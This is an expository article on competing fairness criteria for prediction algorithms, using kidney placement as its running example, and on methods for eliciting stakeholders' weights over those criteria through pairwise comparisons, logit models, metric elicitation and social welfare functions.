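# Learning and combining stakeholders' weights over competing fairness criteria

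## Competing fairness criteria and the problem of weighting them

A fairness criterion is a measurable condition on a decision procedure, for instance that it make errors equally often for men and for women. Researchers have proposed dozens of such criteria for the algorithms that help decide who gets a loan, bail or a transplant. Outside special cases, no procedure can meet all the popular criteria at once, so somebody has to decide how much each one counts. One approach is to ask the stakeholders, meaning anyone who runs the procedure, is affected by it or has the task of judging it. Researchers collect their judgements, infer how heavily each person weighs each criterion, and combine the results into a single weighting for the group. The methods come from machine learning, the statistics of choice, and social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

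Kidney offers are a good example. In the United States, a kidney from a deceased donor can match thousands of people on the waiting list, and it deteriorates while surgeons consider it. *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (Telukunta, Rao and colleagues, 2024) studies a predictor that estimates the probability that a given kidney will be accepted for a given patient.

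Suppose that a 67-year-old patient and a transplant surgeon both call such a predictor unfair to people over 50. The patient looks at cases where the surgeon refused the kidney. Among these, the predictor had predicted acceptance far more often for younger patients. If a hospital uses the predictions to decide which surgeon hears of a kidney first, younger patients will therefore more often get priority for kidneys that their surgeons then refuse. The surgeon objects that predictions of acceptance come true less often for older patients, which makes them less reliable for that group.

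### The criteria

Both complaints compare groups by a conditional probability. Here $A$ is the patient's age group, $\hat Y=1$ is a prediction of acceptance, $Y=1$ is an actual acceptance, and $R$ is the predicted probability of acceptance before rounding to yes or no. Each criterion requires the quantity in its row to be the same in every group.

| Criterion | In words | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
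| Statistical parity | share of patients with a positive prediction | $P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=a)$ |
| Equal opportunity | share with a positive prediction among actual acceptances | $P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, A=a)$ |
| Predictive equality | share with a positive prediction among actual refusals | $P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=0, A=a)$ |
| Predictive parity | share of positive predictions that come true | $P(Y=1 \mid \hat Y=1, A=a)$ |
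| Calibration | share of acceptances among patients with score $r$, which must equal $r$ | $P(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=a)$ |
| Accuracy equality | share of predictions that are correct | $P(\hat Y=Y \mid A=a)$ |

The patient is complaining about predictive equality and the surgeon about predictive parity. Telukunta and colleagues use "calibration" for what the table calls predictive parity, but the two differ. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that a well-calibrated score can fail predictive parity once someone applies a threshold, because the groups' scores may be distributed differently above it. $Y$ records what surgeons did, since the health outcome takes years to observe, so equal opportunity here protects only those patients for whom surgeons were already willing to accept.

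The chapter *Classification* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* sorts the criteria into three families. Independence ($R \perp A$) requires the score to be statistically independent of group membership; for yes-or-no predictions, this is statistical parity. Separation ($R \perp A \mid Y$) allows the score to depend on group membership only through the outcome; for yes-or-no predictions, this is equal opportunity and predictive equality together. Sufficiency ($Y \perp A \mid R$) requires that group membership add no information about the outcome once the score is known. Calibration within each group implies sufficiency, and predictive parity is one part of sufficiency for yes-or-no predictions. Accuracy equality fits none of the families. It counts both kinds of error together, so a predictor can satisfy it by overlooking acceptable older patients as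 often as it wrongly flags younger ones.

### Why no predictor meets them all

When the base rate $p$ (here the share of patients whose surgeons accept) differs between groups, no two of the three families of criteria can be satisfied together, except in degenerate cases.

Independence and separation conflict when two groups have different actual acceptance rates $p$. A group's rate of positive predictions is $p \cdot TPR + (1-p) \cdot FPR$, where $TPR$ is the true positive rate (the quantity in equal opportunity) and $FPR$ is the false positive rate (the quantity in predictive equality). If the groups share both rates but differ in $p$, their rates of positive predictions can be equal only when $TPR = FPR$, and such a predictor cannot distinguish acceptances from refusals. Independence and sufficiency conflict for a similar reason. If each score corresponds to the same acceptance rate in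 both groups, and both groups have the same distribution of scores, then their overall acceptance rates must be equal, which contradicts the assumption that $p$ differs.

For separation and sufficiency, Chouldechova gives an identity. Let $PPV$ be the positive predictive value, the share of positive predictions that come true, and $FNR$ the false negative rate, the share of actual acceptances that the predictor misses. A group of $N$ patients contains $Np(1-FNR)$ true positives and $N(1-p)FPR$ false positives. By the definition of $PPV$, the ratio of false to true positives is also $(1-PPV)/PPV$. Equating the two expressions for that ratio and solving gives

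$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR).$$

When $PPV$ and $FNR$ are equal across groups, $FPR$ has to vary with $p$. Suppose surgeons accept for half of the younger patients and a fifth of the older ones (the figures are invented), and an engineer has tuned the predictor to $PPV = 0.8$ and $FNR = 0.2$ in both groups. Of 1,000 younger patients, surgeons accept for 500, and the predictor correctly identifies 400 of them. With $PPV = 0.8$, those 400 true positives come with 100 false positives among the 500 refusals, so the false positive rate is 0.20. Of 1,000 older patients, 160 true positives come with 40 false positives among the 800 refusals, so the rate is 0.05. The surgeon has no remaining complaint, but the patient can still object that the false positive rate is four times as high for younger patients as for older ones.

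The engineer could instead satisfy the patient by letting the older group's false positive rate rise to 0.20. This would add 120 false positives per 1,000 older patients, and only 160 of their 320 positive predictions would be correct. The gaps between the two age groups under each version are as follows.

| Criterion | Version 1: equal predictive value | Version 2: equal error rates |
|---|---|---|
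| Statistical parity | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Equal opportunity | 0 | 0 |
| Predictive equality | 0.15 | 0 |
| Predictive parity | 0 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy equality | 0.12 | 0 |

(The last zero is an accident of the numbers: both error rates happen to be 0.2.)

The conflict became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the label was equally predictive for both groups. The two findings are compatible. In the data that Chouldechova reanalysed, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so predictive parity made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable.

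The conflict disappears if base rates are equal or the predictor is perfect, and there are narrower exceptions. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes one from Reich and Vijaykumar, who show that under certain conditions the score can be calibrated while the yes-or-no decisions based on it have equal error rates. Adding more criteria does not resolve the conflict. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) prove that whenever the groups' data differ, a predictor that satisfies every criterion on a finite list still fails some criterion not on it. Their proof constructs this criterion mathematically, and it may well be one that no patient would complain about. Still, whoever draws up the list chooses which criteria to leave out, and weighting the listed criteria cannot change that choice.

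*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) relates two kinds of unfairness, miscalibration within groups and imbalance between them, for yes-or-no outcomes and scores that are calibrated over the whole population. When each is scaled by how far the groups overlap, the two add up to what the paper calls a total unfairness budget. This budget equals the score's mean squared error times the difference between a group's share of the positive outcomes and its share of the negative ones. A repair that doesn't change accuracy can therefore only swap one kind of unfairness for the other, and one that reduces accuracy increases the total. Because the sum is signed, unfairness in opposite directions cancels out, which many people would find morally unacceptable. Elzayn and Goldin present the identity as descriptive, and it does not settle which split between the two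 kinds of unfairness is right.

Some critics doubt that all these quantities measure fairness. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) points out that a false positive rate depends on who is in the denominator. If the older group in Version 1 gained another 800 patients whom every surgeon would refuse and whom the predictor correctly marks as refusals, its false positive rate would fall from 0.05 to 0.025, though nothing would change for the patients already in it. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues on related grounds that a group's false positive rate is not its members' risk of error, and that unequal rates alone give nobody a grievance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden accepts only calibration within groups as necessary for fairness. *Classification* replies that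 separation draws attention to who is harmed by mistakes, often a group that is already badly off. Anyone whom Hedden persuades will give the patient's complaint a weight of zero, which also answers the weighting question, though other respondents to a survey could outvote them.

### Weights over criteria

A weight vector expresses such an answer in numbers: $w = (w_1, \dots, w_L)$, one non-negative weight for each of $L$ criteria, summing to one. The additive model assumes that a person's overall judgement is the weighted sum of the criterion scores,

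$$\psi = \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l\,\phi_l,$$

where $\phi_l$ is the score on criterion $l$, here the size of the gap between groups, so that a lower $\psi$ is better.

Suppose only the two disputed criteria matter, with weight $w$ on predictive equality and $1-w$ on predictive parity. Version 1 of the predictor then scores $0.15w$ and Version 2 scores $0.30(1-w)$, where lower is better, and they tie at $w = 2/3$. A patient with $w = 0.6$ and a surgeon with $w = 0.1$ have very different weights, but both would choose Version 1. Disagreement over weights affects the choice only when the weights fall on opposite sides of a tie point, which depends on the options available.

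The result also depends on how the gaps are measured, because a weight can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the score it multiplies. Suppose the engineer measures each gap as a ratio, one minus the smaller rate divided by the larger. The 80 per cent rule in American discussions of disparate impact also compares acceptance rates by their ratio. The predictive equality gap in Version 1 becomes 0.75, the predictive parity gap in Version 2 becomes 0.375, and the tie moves to $w = 1/3$. The patient with $w = 0.6$ now favours Version 2, although their views have not changed.

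The additive model also assumes a constant rate of exchange between criteria, so a large enough gain on one can make up for any loss on another. No weight vector in this model can represent the view that a gap above some limit rules a procedure out, whatever its other merits. The kidney rating studies, the one from 2024 and its successor *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues, 2025), still use a weighted sum. Other work uses power means, a family of averages that can emphasize the worst score.

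### Weights over people

Economists have long used a more general device, the social welfare function: a rule that turns several scores or utilities into one number by which to rank the options. The weighted sum above is a simple case, with criterion scores as its inputs. More often the inputs are people's utilities, that is, how well off each person would be. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) sets out the best-known versions: the average utility, the geometric mean, which goes back to John Nash, and the utility of the worst-off person, after John Rawls. One formula connects them,

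$$W_\alpha(u) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i u_i^{\,1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \ge 0,\ \alpha \ne 1),$$

with $\sum_i \log u_i$ at $\alpha = 1$. As *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) explains, the weight on a small gain to person $i$ is proportional to $u_i^{-\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 0$ everyone's gain counts the same. At $\alpha = 1$ a gain to someone half as well off counts double, at $\alpha = 2$ it counts four times as much, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit only the worst-off person matters.

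That formula contains no fairness criterion, so it can be used to judge the criteria independently. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, fix how many people a procedure may select, find the selection that maximises $W_\alpha$, and check which criteria it meets. Their stylised model has two groups, with the protected group worse off to begin with, and spreads the benefits from selection evenly over a range. When protected people gain somewhat less from selection and the procedure selects 60% of everyone, the best selection satisfies statistical parity at $\alpha = 0.833$. At $\alpha = 1$, the best selection typically includes a larger share of the protected group than of the other group. In another case, selection harms a third of the protected group, as when a mortgage ends in eviction, and no value of $\alpha$ yields parity if the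 procedure must select 80% of everyone. Equal opportunity is a less useful guide when there are exactly as many places as qualified people, because then only a perfectly accurate selection satisfies it. Chen and colleagues also find predictive parity to be of limited use.

The approach moves the weighting problem elsewhere, since someone must still set $\alpha$ and assign a utility to receiving or missing a kidney, which is harder. Weights on fairness criteria and weights on people's gains also cannot replace each other. For example, a patient who gives predictive equality a weight of 0.7 has not said whether a gain to the sickest person on the list should count double.

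### From judgements to a decision

Learning weights over fairness criteria starts with collecting people's judgements. In a pairwise judgement, a respondent says which of two options is better, and sometimes by how much. In a Likert rating, a respondent places a single option on an ordered scale, such as 1 (completely unfair) to 7 (completely fair). This step requires choosing whom to ask and what to show them, since respondents who never see the refusals, for example, cannot react to a gap in predictive equality.

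A model of each judge then links the judge's answers to a weight vector. The model needs both a formula, such as the additive model, and a way to handle inconsistent answers, since real answers rarely fit any weights exactly. Inconsistency is usually handled with a logit model, in which the probability of an answer rises smoothly with its advantage over the other answers. The analyst chooses the criteria, the scale for each, and how much misfit to attribute to noise before questioning the formula.

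Aggregation produces the social weighting, the single weight vector the group adopts. An aggregation rule may average individual weight vectors, or it may fit one vector to everyone's answers at once, as the kidney studies do. The choice of rule can determine the outcome. For example, three judges who measure gaps as differences might put weights of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1 on predictive equality. The first two weights are above the tie point of two thirds, so those judges prefer Version 2 and a majority vote selects it. The average weight is 0.5, which is below the tie point, so averaging selects Version 1.

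A hospital or regulator still has to decide whether the social weighting alone determines which predictor it uses or is treated as one piece of advice among others. It also has to decide who may overrule the result and on what grounds.

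## Inferring weights from pairwise comparisons: models and guarantees

A hospital can ask a patient whether they prefer Version 1 or Version 2 of the kidney predictor. Inferring the patient's weights takes more questions, but it helps when there are many versions to rank or when engineers have yet to build them, because the hospital can use the weights to rank options the patient has never seen. If the model that links the patient's answers to the weights is wrong, the ranking may be wrong too.

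### What one choice reveals

Suppose a judge compares options $A$ and $B$, whose gaps on the criteria are $\phi^A$ and $\phi^B$. Under the additive model, a judge who prefers $A$ must have weights that satisfy

$$\sum_l w_l\,(\phi^A_l - \phi^B_l) < 0.$$

If the sum equals zero, the options tie, and the weight vectors for which this happens lie on a plane. The plane cuts the set of possible weight vectors in two, and the analyst keeps the piece consistent with the judge's answer. With two criteria, the set is a line segment and the cut is a point, such as the tie at $w = 2/3$ between the two versions of the kidney predictor. With three criteria, the set is a triangle and each answer removes the part on one side of a straight line. Every weight vector in the remaining piece fits all the answers so far. If one option has the smaller gap on every criterion, the plane misses the set and the answer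 gives no information about the weights, though choosing the other option may show that the judge has misread the question.

With two criteria, the analyst can choose where to cut. Suppose option $A$ has a gap of $a$ in predictive equality only, and option $B$ has a gap of $b$ in predictive parity only. They tie at $w = b/(a+b)$, where $w$ is again the weight on predictive equality. In a binary search, the analyst picks $a$ and $b$ so that each cut halves the remaining interval. For the patient with $w = 0.6$, the cuts fall at 1/2, 3/4, 5/8, 9/16, 19/32, 39/64 and 77/128. If the patient makes no mistakes, the seven answers leave the interval from 76/128 to 77/128, which is 1/128 wide.

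Each further question halves the interval, so a precision of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ questions. With $L$ criteria there are $L-1$ weights to find, and the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to $L-1$. No scheme for choosing pairs can do much better, because each answer gives at most one bit of information.

However, the analyst cannot choose the gaps entirely freely. Chouldechova's identity relates them to each other and to the base rates, so some combinations are impossible for any predictor.

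### Answers with errors

Binary search cannot recover from a wrong answer. If the patient answers the first question wrongly, the analyst discards every weight above 1/2, including the true one, and after six more correct answers the search ends just below 1/2.

The logit model allows for mistakes. In this setting it is a version of the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. The probability that the judge chooses $A$ over $B$ is

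$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-\tau(\psi_B-\psi_A)\bigr)},$$

where $\psi$ is the weighted sum of gaps and $\tau$ measures how decisive the judge is. At $\tau = 0$ every answer is a coin toss, and as $\tau$ grows the answers approach the error-free case. Bradley and Terry gave each option a strength of its own, whereas here the criteria and the weights determine it.

For question $i$, let $d_i$ be the vector of differences $\phi^B - \phi^A$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the judge chose $A$ and $-1$ if the judge chose $B$. If the errors are independent, the likelihood of $n$ answers is

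$$L(w,\tau) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1+\exp(-y_i\,\tau\, w\cdot d_i)}.$$

The analyst chooses the $w$ and $\tau$ that maximize this likelihood. This is ordinary logistic regression without an intercept, with coefficients $\beta = \tau w$. Since the weights sum to one, $\tau$ is the sum of the coefficients and $w$ is $\beta/\tau$. The log-likelihood is concave in $\beta$, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. Each answer now makes some weight vectors more plausible than others without eliminating any.

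Repeating a question reduces the risk of error. For the earlier pair that ties at $t = b/(a+b)$, let $s = a+b$. The judge picks $B$, the option without a gap in predictive equality, with probability $P = 1/(1+e^{-\tau s(w-t)})$. Suppose $\tau s = 10$. When the tie is at 0.5, the patient with $w = 0.6$ picks $B$ 73% of the time, so a single answer is wrong 27% of the time. If the analyst asks five times and goes with the majority, the risk of error falls to 12%, and with nine repeats it falls to 7%. But when the tie is only 0.01 away from the patient's weight, a single answer is wrong nearly half the time, and reaching the same 7% takes about 900 repeats. The last rounds of a binary search therefore need by far the most repeats.

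Fitting all the answers together is more efficient than taking majorities, but it has the same limit. If the analyst knows $\tau$, the standard error of the estimated weight after $n$ answers is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\tau s\sqrt{n\,P(1-P)}},$$

which is $2/(\tau s\sqrt{n})$ for pairs close to a tie. With $\tau s = 10$, a hundred answers give a standard error of 0.02. A standard error of 1/256, half the width of the interval that seven error-free answers leave, takes about 2,600. Halving the error now means asking four times as many questions, where binary search needed one more. The formula also shows which questions are worth asking: $P(1-P)$ is largest when the options are evenly matched, and $s$ is large when they differ a great deal on both criteria.

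Repeating a single pair also cannot separate a judge's weight from their decisiveness, because the answers depend only on the product $\tau s(w-t)$. A judge who picks $B$ 73% of the time might have a weight 0.1 above the tie and be fairly decisive, or a weight 0.2 above it and be half as decisive. A second pair with a different tie point separates the two. If the patient picks $B$ 73% of the time when the tie is at 0.5 and 27% of the time when it is at 0.7, with the same $s$, then $w = 0.6$ and $\tau s = 10$. Varying the pairs also makes it harder for judges to repeat an answer from memory, which would add no information. It does not help if their views shift between sittings, as surveys suggest they often do.

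Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, finds that greater precision similarly requires more answers in the related problem of learning how far a community will let a predictor's scores differ between similar people. On a family of constructed cases, judgements of who is similar to whom are enough to repair the scores with at most twice the smallest possible change. Coming within a fraction $\alpha$ of the smallest change requires a number of further answers that grows as $1/\alpha^2$ in the worst case.

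### Eliciting error costs and fairness weights together

Judges care about accuracy as well as fairness, and a predictor with small gaps may simply make many errors in every group. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, give a procedure for learning both concerns, and the trade-off between them, from pairwise choices. They assume that the judge ranks predictors by a cost of the form

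$$\Psi = (1-\lambda)\,\langle a, r\rangle + \lambda \sum_{u<v} \langle b^{uv}, |r^u - r^v|\rangle .$$

Here $r$ lists the overall error rates, one for each way of mistaking one outcome for another, and $r^u$ lists the same rates for group $u$. The angle brackets denote a weighted sum. The vector $a$ holds the costs of the errors, $b^{uv}$ holds the weights on the gaps between groups $u$ and $v$, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, says how much fairness counts against accuracy. For a kidney predictor with two age groups, this becomes

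$$\Psi = (1-\lambda)(a_1 FNR + a_2 FPR) + \lambda\bigl(b_1|\Delta FNR| + b_2|\Delta FPR|\bigr),$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the groups. So $b_1$ is the weight on equal opportunity and $b_2$ the weight on predictive equality. (The paper scales these vectors by their squares, but dividing by the sum turns them into weights that add up to one.)

This formula cannot express the surgeon's complaint, because predictive parity compares ratios that depend on base rates as well as error rates. Hiranandani and colleagues leave such ratios to future work. Statistical parity does not fit the formula either when base rates differ. A surgeon who cares only about predictive parity could still answer every question, but the procedure would return weights on two criteria the surgeon does not care about.

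Binary search needs a cost that is linear in the error rates, but the absolute values in $\Psi$ create a kink wherever two groups' error rates are equal. The procedure therefore keeps each batch of questions in a region where $\Psi$ is linear.

1. **Error costs.** The analyst offers pairs of predictors whose error rates are the same in every group. The gaps are then zero, so the choices depend only on $a$, and binary search finds the ratios between its entries.
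2. **Fairness weights.** One group now gets a trivial predictor, for instance one that predicts acceptance for everybody, and the analyst varies the error rates of the other group. The trivial predictor's error rates are all 0 or 1, so the sign of every gap is clear in advance and the absolute values drop out. Binary search finds a mixture of $a$ and $b$, from which the analyst removes the part due to $a$. Since each search finds only ratios, it takes a second one, with a different trivial predictor, to pin down $b$. With $m$ groups, the analyst splits them into two camps in $m(m-1)/2$ different ways and solves the resulting equations.
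3. **Trade-off.** All groups but one get random guesses, and the remaining group gets error rates at least as high as those of guessing, so that the signs stay fixed again. For any guess at $\lambda$, the analyst can compute which of these rates would be best if the guess were right. The judge compares the results of two guesses. The true cost has a single peak over the guesses, at the judge's own $\lambda$, so binary search works here too.

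Each question also has to use error rates that some predictor can achieve. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that if the data contain some information about the outcome in every group, there is a ball of achievable rates around those of random guessing, and they draw the varying rates from it. As a result, the judge has to compare predictors that no hospital would consider using, because they are not much better than a coin flip or predict acceptance for every older patient.

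With $q$ kinds of error, learning the error costs takes on the order of $q\log(1/\varepsilon)$ questions, learning the fairness weights takes $\frac{m(m-1)}{2}\,q\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and learning the trade-off takes $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The total grows in proportion to the number of unknowns, as in the simple search with two criteria.

This noise model assumes that the judge always answers correctly when the two costs differ by more than a threshold $\varepsilon_\Omega$, and may answer in any way when they are closer. The bound on the error in $a$ is of order $\sqrt{q}\,(\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon_\Omega/\rho})$, where $\rho$ is the radius of the ball. More questions reduce $\varepsilon$ but not the second term, because a judge may get a close pair wrong every time. However, unlike the logit model, this one excludes careless mistakes on easy questions.

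Hiranandani and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated judges, each answering according to a randomly generated cost $\Psi$. They ran 100 judges for each combination of two to five outcomes and two to five groups, and recovered parameters close to the true ones. The error in $a$ grew with the number of outcomes, the error in $\lambda$ with the number of groups, and the error in the fairness weights with both. Their formula for the number of questions gives about 550 for the smallest case and about 68,000 for the largest, at a search tolerance of 0.001.

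They also ranked 100 classifiers on each of four real datasets. The recovered costs reproduced the simulated judges' rankings almost perfectly and did better than standard choices such as equal weights. Baselines with weights in the right order but of the wrong size also did worse, which is a reason to measure the weights and not just rank the criteria. Since the judges were programs that used exactly the assumed formula, these results confirm the mathematics but don't show whether people judge this way.

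### A test with ten people

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, ran the first test of metric elicitation on people. The test covered a single weight and no fairness terms. Ten people aged 25 to 28, all with graduate education, compared systems for diagnosing breast cancer, shown as flow charts and bar charts of correct and incorrect predictions per 100 patients. A binary search estimated how much each person valued correctly clearing a healthy patient relative to correctly detecting a cancer, and stopped when the interval for the weight was at most 0.05 wide. The weights on clearing healthy patients ranged from 0.03 to 0.36. The researchers then asked each person fifteen more questions. The inferred weights predicted 73% to 100% of each person's answers, and at least 87% for nine of the ten people.

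They point out that they had no baseline for these match rates. A rough one can be worked out from *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021), a thesis that describes the same study more fully. The fifteen pairs were drawn at random from a disc of possible results. If the draws favoured no direction, one system was better on both counts in about half the pairs, and any positive weights would have predicted the choice in those pairs. Across all pairs drawn this way, equal weights would agree with a typical participant's weights about 80% of the time, and the rule "always take the system that detects more cancers" would agree about 95% of the time. The high match rates are therefore weak evidence that the search found each person's own trade-off.

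The interviews are more informative. All the participants said that a missed cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse, and they found it easier to compare two systems. This favours pairwise choices over the direct questions about ratios that the analytic hierarchy process uses in American organ allocation. Hiranandani also observed, but did not time, people taking longer over close pairs, as we would expect if close pairs produce more errors.

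### Squared gaps

In the 2020 formula, a gap of 0.2 counts twice as much as a gap of 0.1. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) replaces the absolute gaps with a quadratic function of them. With squared gaps, 0.2 counts four times as much as 0.1, so the formula can represent a judge who objects more to one large gap than to two gaps half its size. The function can also include products of gaps, for judges who think that being disadvantaged on two error rates at once is worse than the two disadvantages added together.

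A smooth curve looks straight from close up, so the analyst can run the linear search in several small neighbourhoods and reconstruct the curve from the slopes. The neighbourhoods must be small enough for a straight line to be a good approximation, but if they are too small, the options are so alike that the judge makes more mistakes. Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues prove that the number of questions is close to the minimum for a formula this general. In their simulations, with a looser tolerance of 0.01, the search took an average of 332 questions for two outcomes and two groups, and about 19,000 for five of each. Few people would answer even 332. The paper recommends reducing the number of unknowns, for instance by giving similar kinds of error the same cost. It also suggests live experiments on websites, where the behaviour of many users decides each comparison, but these measure what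 keeps users engaged, which may differ from what they consider fair.

### Learning how far one score can make up for another

A power mean has a parameter that controls how far a high score can compensate for a low one. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, study how to learn it from a policy maker's decisions, such as those of American health officials about closing schools and restaurants during the pandemic. The inputs are the utilities $u_1, \dots, u_d$ that an option gives to $d$ people, and the weights $w_i$ are weights on people:

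$$M(u; w, p) = \Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i u_i^{\,p}\Bigr)^{1/p} \quad (p \neq 0), \qquad M(u; w, 0) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} u_i^{\,w_i}.$$

With equal weights, the power mean ranks options as the earlier function $W_\alpha$ does, with $p = 1-\alpha$. It equals the average utility at $p = 1$ and is close to the utility of the worst-off person when $p$ is very low. The power mean also allows $p$ above 1, and it approaches the utility of the best-off person as $p$ rises towards $+\infty$. Pardeshi and colleagues mistakenly label this last case "egalitarian", while *Optimal Voting* (2026) describes it correctly.

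Suppose one policy gives two people utilities of (4, 4) and another gives them (1, 9), and both people have equal weight. The power mean of (4, 4) is 4 whatever $p$ is. That of (1, 9) rises with $p$: it is 3 at $p = 0$, 5 at $p = 1$, and at $p = 0.5$ it is

$$\Bigl(\tfrac12\sqrt{1}+\tfrac12\sqrt{9}\Bigr)^2 = 4.$$

The policies (4, 4) and (1, 9) tie at $p = 0.5$, so a judge who chooses (4, 4) has a $p$ below 0.5 and one who chooses (1, 9) has a $p$ above it. The analyst can then test a different threshold by changing one of the policies. Since (3, 3) ties with (1, 9) at $p = 0$, a judge who prefers (4, 4) to (1, 9) and (1, 9) to (3, 3) has a $p$ between 0 and 0.5. With more than two people, the preference between two options can switch several times as $p$ rises. This makes learning harder, though the number of switches is limited.

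Pardeshi and colleagues calculate how many examples are enough to learn the function. The table shows the order of growth of this number, omitting constants and the dependence on the desired accuracy. All utilities lie between $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$, with $\xi = u_{\max}(u_{\max}-u_{\min})$ and $\kappa = \log(u_{\max}/u_{\min})$.

| What the judge supplies | Known weights | Unknown weights |
|---|---|---|
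| A welfare value for each option | $\xi^2$ | $\xi^2\, d\log d$ |
| Error-free comparisons | $\log d$ | $d\log d$ |
| Comparisons, each wrong with probability $\rho$ | $\log d/(1-2\rho)^2$ | $d\log d/(1-2\rho)^2$ |
| Comparisons with logit errors | $\tau_{\max}^2\kappa^2$ | $\tau_{\max}^2\kappa^2\, d\log d$ |

Most of the cost comes from not knowing the weights. In the third row, an error rate of 25% multiplies the number of examples by 4 and an error rate of 40% multiplies it by 25. That row treats all pairs as equally hard. In the last row, close pairs are harder:

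$$P(u \succ v) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-\tau[\log M(u)-\log M(v)]\bigr)} = \frac{M(u)^\tau}{M(u)^\tau+M(v)^\tau}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with $M^\tau$ as the strength of an option. A judge with $p = 1$ gives (1, 9) a mean of 5 and (4, 4) a mean of 4, and so picks (1, 9) with a probability of 56% if $\tau = 1$ and 90% if $\tau = 10$. ($\tau_{\max}$ in the table is an upper limit on $\tau$.)

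In metric elicitation, the analyst designs every question and ends up with parameters close to the judge's. Pardeshi and colleagues instead assume that the examples are random draws, which suits records of past decisions better. Their bounds guarantee that the learned function will predict further examples from the same source almost as well as the best power mean would, but its $p$ and weights could still be wrong if the examples happen not to depend on them.

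In their experiments, Pardeshi and colleagues simulated a judge whose $p$ and weights they chose themselves. They used utilities from an earlier food donation project, which had modelled the preferences of 18 donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations. The learned functions came close to the true ones as the number of examples grew and the noise fell. But when the judge had $p = -1.62$ and supplied only comparisons, the estimates of $p$ varied more than when the judge supplied welfare values. Pardeshi and colleagues suspect that changes in a negative $p$ make little difference to the fit. The earlier example also suggests that once a judge cares mostly about the worst-off person, it is hard to infer exactly how much from their choices. The power mean of (1, 9) rises from 5 to 6.4 between $p = 1$ and $p = 2$, but only from 1.26 to 1.41 between $p = -3$ and $p = -2$.

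The same formula works with criterion scores in place of utilities. The scores must be positive and higher must be better, so we define each as one minus the gap. At $p = 1$ this is the additive model, in which criteria trade off at a constant rate. As $p$ falls, a good score on one criterion compensates less for a bad score on another, until only the worst score matters. Version 1 of the kidney predictor scores 0.85 on predictive equality and 1 on predictive parity, and Version 2 scores 1 and 0.70. A judge with a weight of 0.7 on predictive equality chooses Version 2 at $p = 1$. If $p$ is below about $-0.6$, the same weight leads the judge to choose Version 1, because Version 2's score of 0.70 on predictive parity now lowers its overall score more.

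So a judge who chooses Version 1 may care less about predictive equality than an additive judge who chooses Version 2, or may care just as much but be less willing to let one criterion compensate for another. An analyst who assumes $p = 1$ will always conclude that the judge cares less about predictive equality.

### What the guarantees take for granted

More answers do not correct a mistake of that kind, but only narrow the range of weights around values that describe the judge badly. One possible check is to add the same gap to both options. This should not change an additive judge's choice, so a judge whose choice changes is not additive. An analyst can also use a richer formula, but it has more unknowns and requires more questions. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) adds costs and rewards that do not depend on the table of correct and incorrect predictions, but it was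 tested only on synthetic data.

All these methods also assume that one judge with one set of weights gave all the answers. Hiranandani and colleagues say that the judge could be a group of experts or a whole population of users, but the guarantees then require the group to answer as one consistent person would. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) drops that requirement. It gives each person their own weight vector and studies how much an analyst can learn about the distribution of weight vectors when each person answers only a few questions. One comparison per person is enough to estimate the average weight vector efficiently. Two comparisons per person, or one in which the person also indicates how strong the preference is, are enough in principle to identify the full distribution, but accurate estimates require far more people.

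The difference matters whenever the goal is something other than the best average. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), which is about people rating AI responses, compares a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian would prefer the first response. According to the results it reviews, one comparison per person is not enough to determine which of two responses an egalitarian should prefer, even in simple models, while two are enough under mild conditions. Asking a few people many questions is therefore not interchangeable with asking many people one question each, even if both produce the same number of answers. Once the analyst has the individual weights, combining them is a separate problem.

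Finally, the judge has to understand the options. Ali and colleagues' participants were uncomfortable with questions about conditional probabilities, and after a few rounds they tended to ignore the bar charts. Several wanted to know more about the expense, worry and side effects a false alarm would cause a patient. A fairness version with two age groups would double the number of error rates in each question.

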